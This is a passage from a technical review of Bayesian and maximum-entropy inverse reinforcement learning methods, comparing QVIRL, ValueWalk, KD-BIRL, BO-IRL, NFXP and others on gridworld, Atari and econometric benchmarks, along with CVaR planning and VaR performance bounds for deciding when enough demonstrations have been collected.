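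Predicted behaviour is QVIRL's weakest result. Its action probabilities differ from the reference by a total variation distance of 0.207, so in a typical state about a fifth of the probability is on different actions. AVRIL's distance is only slightly larger. Predicted actions depend on small differences between the values of neighbouring squares, so QVIRL could get each square's reward distribution nearly right and still predict the wrong action. Errors in the correlations or in the averaged softmax could cause this, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

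Four of QVIRL's five authors also wrote the paper on ValueWalk, its reference sampler. Bajgar and colleagues found that ValueWalk agreed with PolicyWalk, which gives the reference some independent support. But the same team designed the gridworlds, adapted AVRIL and chose the measures, so an outside replication would be useful.

QVIRL saves a modest amount of time on problems of this size. It took between 2 and 15 minutes per run on one processor core for everything except Atari games. The supplement gives no time for ValueWalk. At the speeds measured earlier on grids of 36 and 144 squares, ValueWalk would need about an hour for 5,000 effective samples on a 64-square problem and about 12 minutes for 1,000, so someone with a single problem of that size could run it instead.

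### Returns and the worst cases

Users can also choose a cautious policy from a posterior. The optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return, but it may do very badly if the true reward is one of the less likely candidates. Suppose one policy returns 12 under nine of ten equally likely rewards and −60 under the tenth, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.8, but many users would prefer the second.

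Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures this danger by averaging the return over the worst cases only, here the worst 10%. It is −60 for the first policy and 4 for the second. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, showed how to find the policy with the highest CVaR, given a set of sampled rewards. For returns X, the CVaR at the 10% level is the largest value, over all numbers σ, of

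σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / 0.1.

A policy's return under each sampled reward is a linear function of its expected discounted visits to each state and action. The program can therefore optimise the visits and σ together by linear programming, which maximises a linear objective under linear constraints. It can't first average the samples into one reward, as it can when maximising expected return, because the average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are.

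Brown and colleagues let users mix CVaR with expected return. They argue that a car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum cleaner needs less caution around an unfamiliar floor pattern. Preparing for the worst imaginable reward can be excessive even for the car, which might then never merge onto a busy motorway. CVaR can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a cautious policy based on this relative measure imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and tries to do better where the posterior is confident.

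Bajgar and colleagues illustrate cautious planning with a small gridworld in which the agent knows the reward of every square except one. After one demonstration, the agent starts in a corner the demonstrator didn't start from and can cut through that square or go around it. If the agent plans with QVIRL's mean reward, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut is worth only 2.7, so it goes around.

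In the 100 gridworlds, they calculated two policies from each method's posterior, one for the mean reward and one that maximises CVaR. The scores use the earlier scale, on which a random policy earns 0 and the optimal policy 100 under the true reward. The last two columns use the ValueWalk samples to score every policy.

| Policy | True return | Average return over the posterior | Average in the worst 10% of cases |
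|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

Even with ValueWalk's nearly exact inference, the mean-reward policy scores 24.6 points below the optimum. The demonstrations miss most of the squares and episodes start on a random square, so the agent often has to act where it has little evidence. Replacing ValueWalk with QVIRL lowers the score by another 4.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 2, so the real difference could be close to zero. Collecting more demonstrations would therefore help these policies much more than improving the approximation.

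AVRIL's mean-reward policy, which comes from planning with the inferred reward, does worse than acting at random. This is compatible with AVRIL's good record as an imitator, because in imitation the Q-network chooses the actions. Optimising CVaR raises AVRIL's true return to 36.7, still about half of QVIRL's.

QVIRL's approximation matters more in the worst cases, where its cautious policy averages 49.7 and ValueWalk's averages 62.1. Even ValueWalk's ordinary mean-reward policy averages 59.9. Optimising CVaR raised QVIRL's worst-case average by only 0.7, well within the standard errors, and lowered its average return over the posterior by 16.8. For ValueWalk, it raised the worst-case average by 2.2 and lowered the average return by 4.4.

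Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. One likely reason is the long tails of low rewards seen in the 3×3 example, since a Gaussian with the right mean and variance would underestimate how bad the worst rewards can be. Correlations also matter, because a route whose squares are likely to be bad together is riskier than their separate distributions imply. A user who wants a posterior mainly to avoid disasters therefore has more reason to spend the extra computation on sampling than one who only wants a good average.

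### Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari

In larger environments, the program can't compare the prior with the reward distribution in every state, so it compares them on batches of transitions, some from the demonstrations and some from elsewhere, such as trial runs of the current policy. Another setting, again called λ, controls how strongly to weight the prior against the demonstrations. Bayes' rule determines this weight in a finite MDP, but here the user has to choose it, so the width of the intervals partly depends on that choice.

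The prior is a Gaussian process, as in the continuous version of ValueWalk. In Lunar Lander and the driving simulator Highway, training also adjusts the prior's width and how quickly similarity fades with distance, so the result is not a posterior for a prior fixed in advance. Good coverage on the gridworlds therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage in these two environments.

Bajgar and colleagues report only returns and the likelihood of held-out actions for these tasks. The simulators have known rewards, but the paper doesn't compare the inferred rewards with them, and there is no exact posterior as a reference. On Lunar Lander and Highway, QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning or IQ-Learn, and its results varied less between runs. With 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander or 3 on Highway, all the methods reached the expert's level.

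For the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, the methods learned from screen images and 20 demonstrations. Training QVIRL on a graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

| Method | Pong: score | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: score | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
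| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's scores are close to those of IQ-Learn, which provides no measure of uncertainty. QVIRL's log-likelihoods are much better than any other method's, but part of this advantage comes from how Bajgar and colleagues calculated them. QVIRL averages over its uncertainty, which makes its predictions less extreme, while the other methods use a single set of outputs. Both games have six standard actions, so assigning them equal probability would give a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action, which is better than any method in the table achieves.

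## Other replacements for the exact planner, and what they cost

ValueWalk and QVIRL avoid planning by deriving rewards from Q-values. KD-BIRL and BO-IRL save computation by solving a limited number of planning problems and reusing the results. KD-BIRL solves them in advance and learns from them how rewards affect behaviour, while BO-IRL uses the rewards it has already tried to choose the next one. Many non-Bayesian methods return only one reward, so it is practical for them to plan exactly at every step of the search.

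### Learning the likelihood from solved rewards

Mandyam and colleagues developed KD-BIRL (kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning) partly because they objected to likelihoods based on Q-values. The method needs a training set in which each entry is a state, an action and the known reward the agent was pursuing. An experimenter can build this set by choosing some rewards, solving each with policy iteration and recording how the resulting agents behave. The published version concentrates on cases where such data already exist, such as medical records in which doctors wrote down their treatment goals, though someone would still have to turn those goals into numerical rewards.

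For a candidate reward R, KD-BIRL estimates the probability of a recorded pair (s,a) as

p(s,a|R) = Σ K(d((s,a),(sⱼ,aⱼ))/h) K(d(R,Rⱼ)/h') / Σ K(d(R,Rⱼ)/h'),

where both sums run over the training entries (sⱼ,aⱼ,Rⱼ). K is a Gaussian curve that gives high weight to small distances, d is Euclidean distance, and h and h' control how quickly the weight falls. The formula asks how often agents with similar rewards did something similar. Multiplying these estimates over the demonstrations, and then by the prior, gives the posterior density up to a constant. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can then sample from it without any further planning.

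Suppose we have solved Sam's problem for two rewards, with partying while healthy worth 9 in one and 10 in the other. With β = 1, a healthy Sam parties 45.3% of the time under the first and 65.0% under the second. Interpolation works well for a candidate reward with a value of 9.5, halfway between them. The kernel estimate is the average of the two percentages, 55.2%, close to the exact 55.9%. Extrapolation fails for a candidate with a value of 12, because the nearest solved reward gets almost all the weight and the estimate stays at 65%, while the correct figure is nearly 90%.

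The consistency theorem therefore requires the solved rewards to cover the whole candidate space. As the training set grows and h and h' shrink at suitable rates, the estimated likelihood converges to the true one. If the number of demonstrations also grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on rewards that correctly predict the demonstrator's behaviour. This result also requires the candidates to lie in a bounded region and the prior to give some probability to rewards whose predictions are close to correct.

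The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Covering five possible values for each of four rewards means solving 625 problems, and doing the same for 25 rewards means solving about 3 × 10¹⁷. The proof also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, but an optimal demonstrator's choices switch abruptly when a reward crosses a threshold.

The formula covers the state as well as the action, so it can also count some evidence twice. If a demonstrator walks to a corner, each step towards it is evidence about the reward, and KD-BIRL then counts being in the corner as further evidence. This can make the posterior too narrow.

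### KD-BIRL in gridworlds

On a 2×2 grid with a reward of 1 in one square and 0 elsewhere, KD-BIRL's posterior was more concentrated on the true values than AVRIL's. In one square, AVRIL's distribution was almost flat. Giving AVRIL a prior based on the training rewards didn't solve the problem.

The preprint by Mandyam and colleagues describes KD-BIRL's posterior as comparable to that of Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, while the published version describes it as more concentrated. A more concentrated posterior is not necessarily better. A planner given the transition probabilities can already compute how any reward affects behaviour, so the training set mainly adds information about how reliably the demonstrators act. In the preprint, the original sampler used β = 1 with rewards between 0 and 1. Under this model, a demonstrator who waits one step before heading for the goal loses at most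 1 unit of reward, so the model predicts that demonstrators will often waste time. The actual demonstrators were optimal, which KD-BIRL could learn from its training set, and this may explain its narrower posterior.

A more serious difficulty is that the number of solved rewards limits how much the demonstrations can reveal about the unknown reward. With Gaussian weights, the relative weight of two solved rewards R₁ and R₂ depends on the difference between their squared distances from the candidate R. The squared entries of R cancel in this difference, so R affects the relative weight only through the sum Σ R(s)(R₁(s) − R₂(s)). With k solved rewards, the likelihood therefore depends on at most k − 1 linear combinations of the entries of R, however many demonstrations there are.

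The published 2×2 test of KD-BIRL lists two solved rewards, each with a 1 in a different square. The likelihood can therefore depend only on the difference between those two squares' rewards. If the prior treats the squares independently, the posterior for the other two squares, including the one with the true reward, should equal the prior. KD-BIRL's reported accuracy there must therefore come from something else, such as additional solved rewards or a different formula in the program.

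The same limit helps explain the results on larger grids:

| Environment | Unknown values | Solved rewards | Combinations the likelihood can detect | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid | 25 | 3 | 2 | Highest reward in the correct corner, clear errors in two other squares |
| 10×10 grid | 2 feature weights | 2 | 1 | Correct signs and relative sizes |
| Sepsis simulator | 3 feature weights | 4 | 3 | Lower policy loss than AVRIL with few demonstrations |

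Mandyam and colleagues attribute the errors on the 5×5 grid to the difficulty of kernel density estimation with many unknowns. But even with a perfect estimator of this form, the prior alone would have determined 23 of the 25 dimensions.

On the 10×10 grid, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates, so only the two weights are unknown. KD-BIRL recovered their signs and relative sizes in two tests, with true weights of (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The prior probably helped. In the preprint, it was centred on (0.5, 0.5) in the first test and (0, 0) in the second.

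The preprint alone includes a test on a 4×4 grid to measure the computation saved. For the same number of planning runs, KD-BIRL's sampled rewards had a lower policy loss than the original sampler's. AVRIL counted as using only one run, but its loss stopped improving. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler needs several thousand iterations to converge and that the comparison stops earlier. The result therefore shows which method does better with few planning runs, but doesn't establish which has the better final posterior. The preprint also counts one planning run for every sampling step, although PolicyWalk can skip planning when the old policy remains optimal.

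In the simulated sepsis task, a neural network compressed 46 measurements of the patient and the chosen treatment into three features. KD-BIRL had a lower policy loss than AVRIL when there were fewer than 1,000 recorded state-action pairs from the new task. But the true rewards were weighted sums of these same features, so KD-BIRL was guaranteed to have the right reward model. AVRIL was also scored on the actions its own policy recommended, so its score measured imitation rather than the quality of its inferred reward.

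### BO-IRL: choosing which rewards to solve

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, keep the planner but try to run it as few times as possible. Their method, BO-IRL, works as follows:

1. Solve the MDP for one reward and calculate how probable it makes the demonstrations.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the log-likelihoods found so far. For every untried reward, this gives a predicted log-likelihood and a measure of uncertainty.
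3. Choose the reward with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. This favours rewards that look promising or whose fit is very uncertain.
4. Solve the MDP for that reward and repeat.

A Gaussian process needs to know which rewards are likely to fit equally well. Euclidean distance is a poor guide because potential shaping can move a reward a long way without changing behaviour. BO-IRL therefore compares the demonstrated trajectory τ with a fixed set of random trajectories τ' of the same length from the same starting state:

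ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ'))],

where R(τ) is the trajectory's discounted return. If the demonstration has a return of 5 and two random trajectories have returns of 4 and 3, then ρ = 0.67. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises all three returns equally and leaves ρ unchanged. Other potentials also cancel if the trajectories are long enough or all end in the same state. With several demonstrations, each reward has one value of ρ per demonstration, and the Gaussian process treats rewards with similar values as similar. Calculating ρ takes no planning.

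The table gives the share of runs that reached the demonstrator's average return, and the average number of iterations this took. The gridworld has 36 squares and a reward with three parameters. The road network is that of Börlange, Sweden, with artificial trajectories generated using a reward from an earlier study.

| Method | Gridworld: success | Gridworld: iterations | Road network: success | Road network: iterations |
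|---|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL with ρ | 70% | 16.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| BO-IRL with Euclidean distance | 50% | 30.0 | 80% | 9.5 |
| Original Bayesian IRL | 80% | 630.5 | 80% | 98 |

In the gridworld, BO-IRL needed about a fortieth as many iterations as the original method but succeeded slightly less often. A planner can solve a 36-square grid almost instantly, so the saving would be more useful in environments where one planning run takes hours.

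BO-IRL's "posterior" describes uncertainty about each reward's log-likelihood and is not a distribution over rewards. Running the planner on more rewards shrinks this uncertainty, even if the demonstrations stay the same. To get a posterior over rewards, the user would have to exponentiate the predicted log-likelihoods and multiply the results by a prior. An error of 2 in a log-likelihood would then change that reward's density by a factor of 7.4.

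Balakrishnan and colleagues report that BO-IRL found several regions of well-fitting rewards, while the Bayesian sampler concentrated near the true reward and missed other regions that were equally probable. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior gives equal density to rewards with equal likelihood. The sampler therefore probably hadn't converged, so its narrow distribution isn't evidence against the exact posterior.

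Searching longer for the best fit can also make the inferred reward worse. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a target, and the unknown parameters were a penalty and the distance at which the gripper counted as having arrived. After 11 iterations, BO-IRL had found a short distance, which described the task well. By iteration 90, it had found a much larger distance that made the demonstrations more probable but rewarded the gripper for being anywhere near the target, and the robot's success rate fell. The longer search reduced the optimisation error, but under this reward model the intended reward was not the best fit to the demonstrations.

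### Maximum entropy models

Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, also looks for a reward that fits the demonstrations well. It assigns a probability to each whole trajectory:

P(τ) ∝ q(τ) exp(R(τ)),

where q(τ) is the probability that the environment produces the trajectory's states, given its actions. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory with one more unit of reward is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Among all trajectory distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, this one stays closest to q, so it adds as few other assumptions as possible.

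To fit the reward, the program compares how often the demonstrator visited each state with the frequency the model predicts under the current reward. If the demonstrator visited a state more often than predicted, the program raises that state's reward. These differences are the gradient of the log-likelihood. Each step requires a calculation over all possible trajectories, which takes about as much computation as planning once.

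When transitions are random, the model overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Suppose Sam goes to one party, has a 70% chance of staying healthy, and receives a reward of 2 if healthy or 0 if sick. Because the model gives extra weight to trajectories with high rewards, it predicts a 95% chance that Sam stays healthy. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, corrects this by letting the reward affect only the choice of action. It uses the soft Q-values described earlier.

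### Exact and approximate inference for the same model

The expected visits are hard to calculate directly because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) found that the algorithms Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and 2010 only approximate the expected visits. Most public implementations followed those algorithms.

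The error is easy to see in an environment with two states, where every action leads to either state with equal probability. If the states have rewards of 1 and 0, the trajectory model gives the first state a probability of 73%, because e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. The 2008 algorithm calculates a policy and then follows it through the ordinary transition probabilities, so it gives that state a probability of 50% whatever the rewards are.

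Snoswell and colleagues calculate the visits exactly by splitting each trajectory at the step of interest. A forward pass adds up the weights of all ways to reach each state at that step, and a backward pass adds up the weights of all ways to continue from it. Multiplying the two sums and dividing by the total weight of all trajectories gives the probability of being in that state at that step. If the demonstrations have different lengths, the computation grows with the square of the longest trajectory's length. Padding the shorter ones to full length with an artificial state, without changing their weights, makes it grow linearly instead. In their tests, the padding made the program about 10 times as fast on a 4×4 grid and about 100 times as fast on an 8×8 grid.

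They then compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid where the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. They gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations to learn from and repeated the test 50 times. The error is the policy loss summed over all starting states.

| Algorithm | Error | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 | −133 |
| 2008 approximation | 634.0 | −336 |
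| 2010 approximation | 596.7 | −365 |

The exact algorithm's error is less than a tenth of either approximation's. The model, reward features and demonstrations are the same in each row, so the difference comes from the inference algorithm. Only the ratios between the errors are meaningful, because the study must have used a different scale from the usual version of FrozenLake. In that version, the agent gets a reward of 1 once, so the values of the 16 states can't add up to more than 16.

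The exact algorithm still had some error because it did exact calculations on an inexact model. The demonstrator was optimal but reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes because of the ice. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed episodes, the error fell to zero, probably because the trajectory model assumes good luck and only the lucky episodes remained.

Exact inference also worked on a map of Porto with 292,604 road segments. Training on 13,551 taxi journeys took about eight hours on a 24-core computer. Exact calculation was practical at this size because each road segment leads to only a few others and the reward had just 14 features. The learned reward predicted the drivers' routes better than the 2008 algorithm or a rule that always chose the shortest route. The true reward is unknown, so this test measures only prediction.

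### Changing the reward model but keeping the planner

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the usual weighted sum of features with a neural network. The network calculates a reward for each state, and value iteration solves the MDP. The program then compares expected visits with observed ones as before, and passes the differences back through the network to adjust its weights. The method therefore still plans at every training step.

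They tested it on Binaryworld, a grid of randomly coloured red and blue squares. A square's reward is positive if exactly four squares in the 3×3 block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours can't represent this rule, because changing a given square from red to blue would always have the same effect on the reward, whatever the colours of the others. The network had a lower policy loss than the linear version on both the original grid and new ones. It also did better than a Gaussian process method, whose estimated rewards varied too smoothly. On Objectworld, where the reward depends on distances to coloured objects, the Gaussian process learned a good reward from fewer demonstrations, but the network caught up when given more.

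*Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the imitation software library, compares two reward models in a 4×7 gridworld called Cliffworld. Both runs solve the same MDP exactly and use the demonstrator's exact visit frequencies, so only the reward model differs. With a small neural network, the learned policy matches the demonstrator's average return of 325. A reward linear in the square's coordinates is too simple, and the learned policy's average return is only 116 despite exact planning.

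The network's reward still differed from the true one. Only the top row has positive rewards, but the network gave the squares below it almost the same rewards. Wind blows the agent upwards 30% of the time, so the error had little effect on behaviour, but it could have a larger effect in an environment without wind.

### The nested fixed point estimator

Economists have their own exact method, the nested fixed point estimator (NFXP). John Rust developed it in 1987 to study how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines. It works as follows:

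1. Choose values for the unknown weights in the reward.
2. Solve the MDP for that reward by iterating to a fixed point.
3. Calculate the probability of the recorded choices.
4. Adjust the weights to make those choices more probable, and repeat.

In *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2025) describe this as an inner planning problem within an outer search for the best fit. PolicyWalk has the same structure, but its outer loop samples rewards instead of searching for the best one.

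NFXP also explains apparent mistakes differently. It assumes that each action has a random extra payoff that the decision-maker knows but the researcher doesn't, and that the decision-maker always takes the best action once these payoffs are included. With the usual distribution for the extra payoffs, the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q), where Q is a soft Q-value. Maximum causal entropy IRL makes the same predictions for a given reward.

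econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), part of the documentation for a software package, compares these methods on an 8×8 grid. Moves are deterministic, and 500 simulated agents each take 20 steps from the top left corner towards a goal in the bottom right. The reward combines a step penalty of 0.1, a goal bonus of 10 and a small penalty for distance from the goal. The error is the total variation distance between the estimated and true action probabilities, averaged over three runs.

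| Method | Reward model | Solves the MDP for each candidate? | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFXP | Three correct features | Yes | 0.0004 | 12.0 |
| MPEC | Three correct features | No | 0.0004 | 0.9 |
| CCP | Three correct features | No | 0.0081 | 3.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | None | No | 0.1298 | 0.2 |
| GLADIUS | Neural network | No | 0.2208 | 25.6 |
| Maximum causal entropy | Three correct features | Yes | 0.3632 | 251.1 |
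| Neural maximum causal entropy | Neural network | Yes | 0.3986 | 11.1 |

MPEC adjusts the weights and state values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. CCP infers the weights from the observed action frequencies. GLADIUS trains neural networks to estimate Q-values and the value of what follows each action.

### Why the gridworld errors differ so much

GLADIUS's error is 550 times NFXP's, but we can't attribute that difference to exact planning. MPEC matches NFXP without solving the MDP for each candidate, while the neural version of maximum causal entropy does solve it each time and still has about 1,000 times NFXP's error.

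The reward model explains more of the difference. NFXP, MPEC and CCP compute every reward from the same three weights, so what they learn along the agents' usual routes also applies to squares the agents never visit. A neural network has to learn this pattern from the data. Behavioural cloning does better than GLADIUS here, so GLADIUS's extra structure did not help it predict choices. f-IRL, another tabular method, also does fairly well, with an error of 0.0509, even though it estimates a separate reward for each state and action instead of using a simple formula.

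Maximum causal entropy is the exception, because it failed even with the right features. None of its three runs met its convergence test, and in one the policy collapsed. The collapsed run could account for at most 0.33 of the average, so the other two must have averaged at least 0.045.

econirl blames features that can't be identified from choices. According to its explanation, the step and distance penalties are the same for every action in a square, so they cancel out of the choice probabilities. That is true of the immediate rewards, but the penalties also affect the value of the next square. The actual problem is that the step penalty and the goal bonus can replace each other. If the agent collects the bonus once and γ = 0.95, a penalty of 0.1 per step has the same effect on behaviour as adding 1.9 to the bonus. The distance penalty has its own effect, but each square closer to the goal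 saves only 0.00625 per step, so its weight is hard to estimate.

A numerical failure, such as weights growing too large for the solver, probably contributed to the collapsed policy. An optimiser can drift between weights that fit equally well, but drift alone can't explain the collapse, because weights that fit exactly equally well predict the same behaviour.

econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026) provides a useful control. It simulates Rust's problem with 20 levels of mileage, and choices identify both unknown costs. The true operating cost is 0.01 per mileage level and the true replacement cost is 2.

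| Method | Estimated costs | Error in choice probabilities | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFXP | 0.012, 2.011 | 0.0075 | 0.0007 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.012, 2.011 | 0.0075 | 0.0007 |
| GLADIUS | 0.029, 2.031 | 0.0095 | 0.0773 |
| Neural maximum causal entropy | −0.082, 0.568 | 0.0092 | 3.3450 |

NFXP and maximum causal entropy give the same results to the precision shown, as expected, because with the same features both search for the weights that make the same choices most probable. The failure in the gridworld therefore came from not finding those weights rather than from approximate planning. Maximum causal entropy also failed its convergence test on the bus problem even though its answer was accurate, so that test is a poor guide to accuracy.

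GLADIUS predicts choices almost as well as NFXP, but its estimated operating cost is nearly three times the true value, and planning with its reward loses over 100 times as much return as planning with NFXP's. The neural version of maximum causal entropy also predicts choices well but loses far more return than GLADIUS. That loss is odd, because solving the same MDP with the reward that produced those predictions should give the same behaviour. The study may instead have planned with the two costs in the table, which simplify the network's reward and wrongly make high mileage an advantage.

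Neural methods also need extra information to recover the correct reward. In econirl's *Simulation Study* of GLADIUS, the method receives the true reward for one action in every state, which supplies the one number per state that can't be determined from behaviour. The study warns that a small loss of return isn't enough to show that the reward is correct.

Exact methods can make similar errors when the reward formula is wrong. In econirl's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026), the true reward of a 24-state problem includes the product of two features, but the methods receive only the two features. According to econirl's *Simulation Studies*, leaving out the product causes a small error in predicted choices and a larger loss when the environment changes.

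In econirl's *Abstract MDP 3*, all the classical economic estimators still finished with exact planning over 3,000 states, although their memory use and work per iteration grow with the square of the number of states. But these estimators return only one set of weights, and a Bayesian sampler that plans for every proposal would need many more planning runs. econirl left Bayesian IRL out of its gridworld and bus comparisons, listing it among methods that were either research code or too slow.

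## How the number and choice of demonstrations change the error

With ValueWalk or QVIRL, most of the return lost in the 100 random gridworlds came from having too few demonstrations. More demonstrations would reduce this loss, but how quickly depends on which states the demonstrator visits. If a learner can measure its remaining uncertainty, that measure can guide when to stop collecting demonstrations and where to collect the next one.

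### Why repeated visits stop helping

Suppose β = 1 and we record only weekends that Sam begins healthy. Sam parties on 65% of them, and after n weekends our estimate of the gap between the two Q-values has a standard error of about 2.1/√n. The error is about 0.42 after 25 weekends and 0.21 after 100, so halving it takes four times as many weekends.

These weekends determine only one of the two combinations of Sam's rewards that we can infer from behaviour, no matter how many weekends we record. The posterior keeps narrowing in one direction, but stays about as wide as the prior in the others. The same happens on a grid if every demonstration starts in the same corner and follows the same route. A tenth trajectory sharpens the estimates along the route but adds little about the other squares, unless the reward model links them to squares on the route, for example by giving all muddy squares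 the same penalty.

With more demonstrations, policy loss can fall faster than the error in the reward. Villin and colleagues prove that for a demonstrator that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the reward error, because small errors barely change a nearly optimal policy. Four times as many informative demonstrations then halve the reward error but cut the loss to a quarter.

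### Bounding policy loss without the true reward

Before using a robot, we may want to know how badly its policy could perform. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate this from posterior samples:

1. Choose a policy to evaluate. It can come from any method.
2. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
3. For each reward, subtract the policy's return from the best achievable return. This is the policy loss if that reward is the true one.
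4. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and find a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile.
5. Move a few places further up the list to allow for sampling error.

The quantile in step 4 is the value-at-risk (VaR). It marks where the worst cases begin, whereas CVaR averages over them. For a quantile α, the final position in the list is

k = Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½, rounded up,

where z = 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the loss at position k is at least the true quantile.

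Suppose we want to evaluate the policy of partying when healthy and relaxing when sick. We have 100 posterior samples that differ only in Sam's reward for partying while healthy.

| Reward for partying while healthy | Number of samples | Policy loss, starting healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 or more | 80 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 2 | 7.81 |
| 6 | 1 | 11.38 |

The average loss is 0.56, but the 95th smallest is 4.24. The formula gives k = 99, so the bound is 7.81. With 1,000 samples in the same proportions, k would be 961 and the bound would fall to 4.24. Beyond that, only more demonstrations can lower the bound much. With fewer than 59 samples, even using the largest loss as the bound wouldn't give 95% confidence.

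The bound applies only to the environment in which we calculate the losses. If we calculate them for ordinary weekends, the bound can approach zero even if the posterior never rules out the sickness-seeking reward, and it would then not limit the loss in the flu season.

### How tight the bounds were

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9×9 gridworlds in which each square had one of eight terrain types with unknown rewards. The demonstrator was optimal, and each demonstration lasted 100 steps. They scaled the eight rewards so that their absolute values added up to one, so with γ = 0.9, no policy's expected return could be more than 10 below the optimal policy's.

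The table compares the paper's bounds with an earlier one by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, which relies on how closely average behaviour in a sample matches the demonstrator's long-run average. The paper describes the figures in the VaR rows as the average amount by which the bound exceeded the true loss.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of bounds that held |
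|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

After nine demonstrations, the older bound is still almost five times the largest possible loss, so it excludes no possible loss. It would fall to 0.94 only after 23,146 demonstrations.

The older bound holds for any reward, however implausible, while the VaR bound depends on the prior and the model of the demonstrator, both of which suited this test. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time but set β to 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds.

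They also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because frequent pairs could dominate the likelihood. This does little harm if the demonstrator is optimal. But if the demonstrator is noisy, four good choices and one mistake in the same state would become one of each, making the two actions look equally good.

In a driving simulator, the bounds also ranked three policies correctly after one demonstration of safe driving. The bounds were 0.85 for a policy that never crashed, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler worst-case bound, which compares how often the policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, ranked the crash-free policy last because it allowed for a reward that strongly penalised that policy's preference for the right-hand lane, although the demonstration made such a reward unlikely.

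### Deciding when to stop

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) turned the bound into a stopping rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the policy loss by the loss of a random policy, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. After each demonstration, the robot samples the posterior again, plans with the MAP reward and calculates the 95% VaR bound for the resulting policy. It stops asking for demonstrations once the bound falls below a threshold the user has chosen. A threshold of 0.3, for example, requires confidence that the policy achieves at least 70% of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

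On 5×5 gridworlds with four features, the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. This speed depends on having only a few unknown weights.

Trinh and colleagues compared their VaR rule with two simpler stopping rules. The first stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the learned policy unchanged. In gridworld and driving tasks, it needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the VaR rule but often stopped before the policy was good enough, because repetitive demonstrations can also leave a policy unchanged. The second sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy predicts them all. It was about as accurate as the VaR rule but needed more demonstrations.

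In a study with 11 people, the VaR rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the gridworld's states, compared with 45% and 64% for the simpler rules. In the driving task, it stopped after 25%, compared with 69% and 60%. Participants rated the VaR rule's policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated demonstrators who acted in randomly chosen states. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people tended to choose informative examples.

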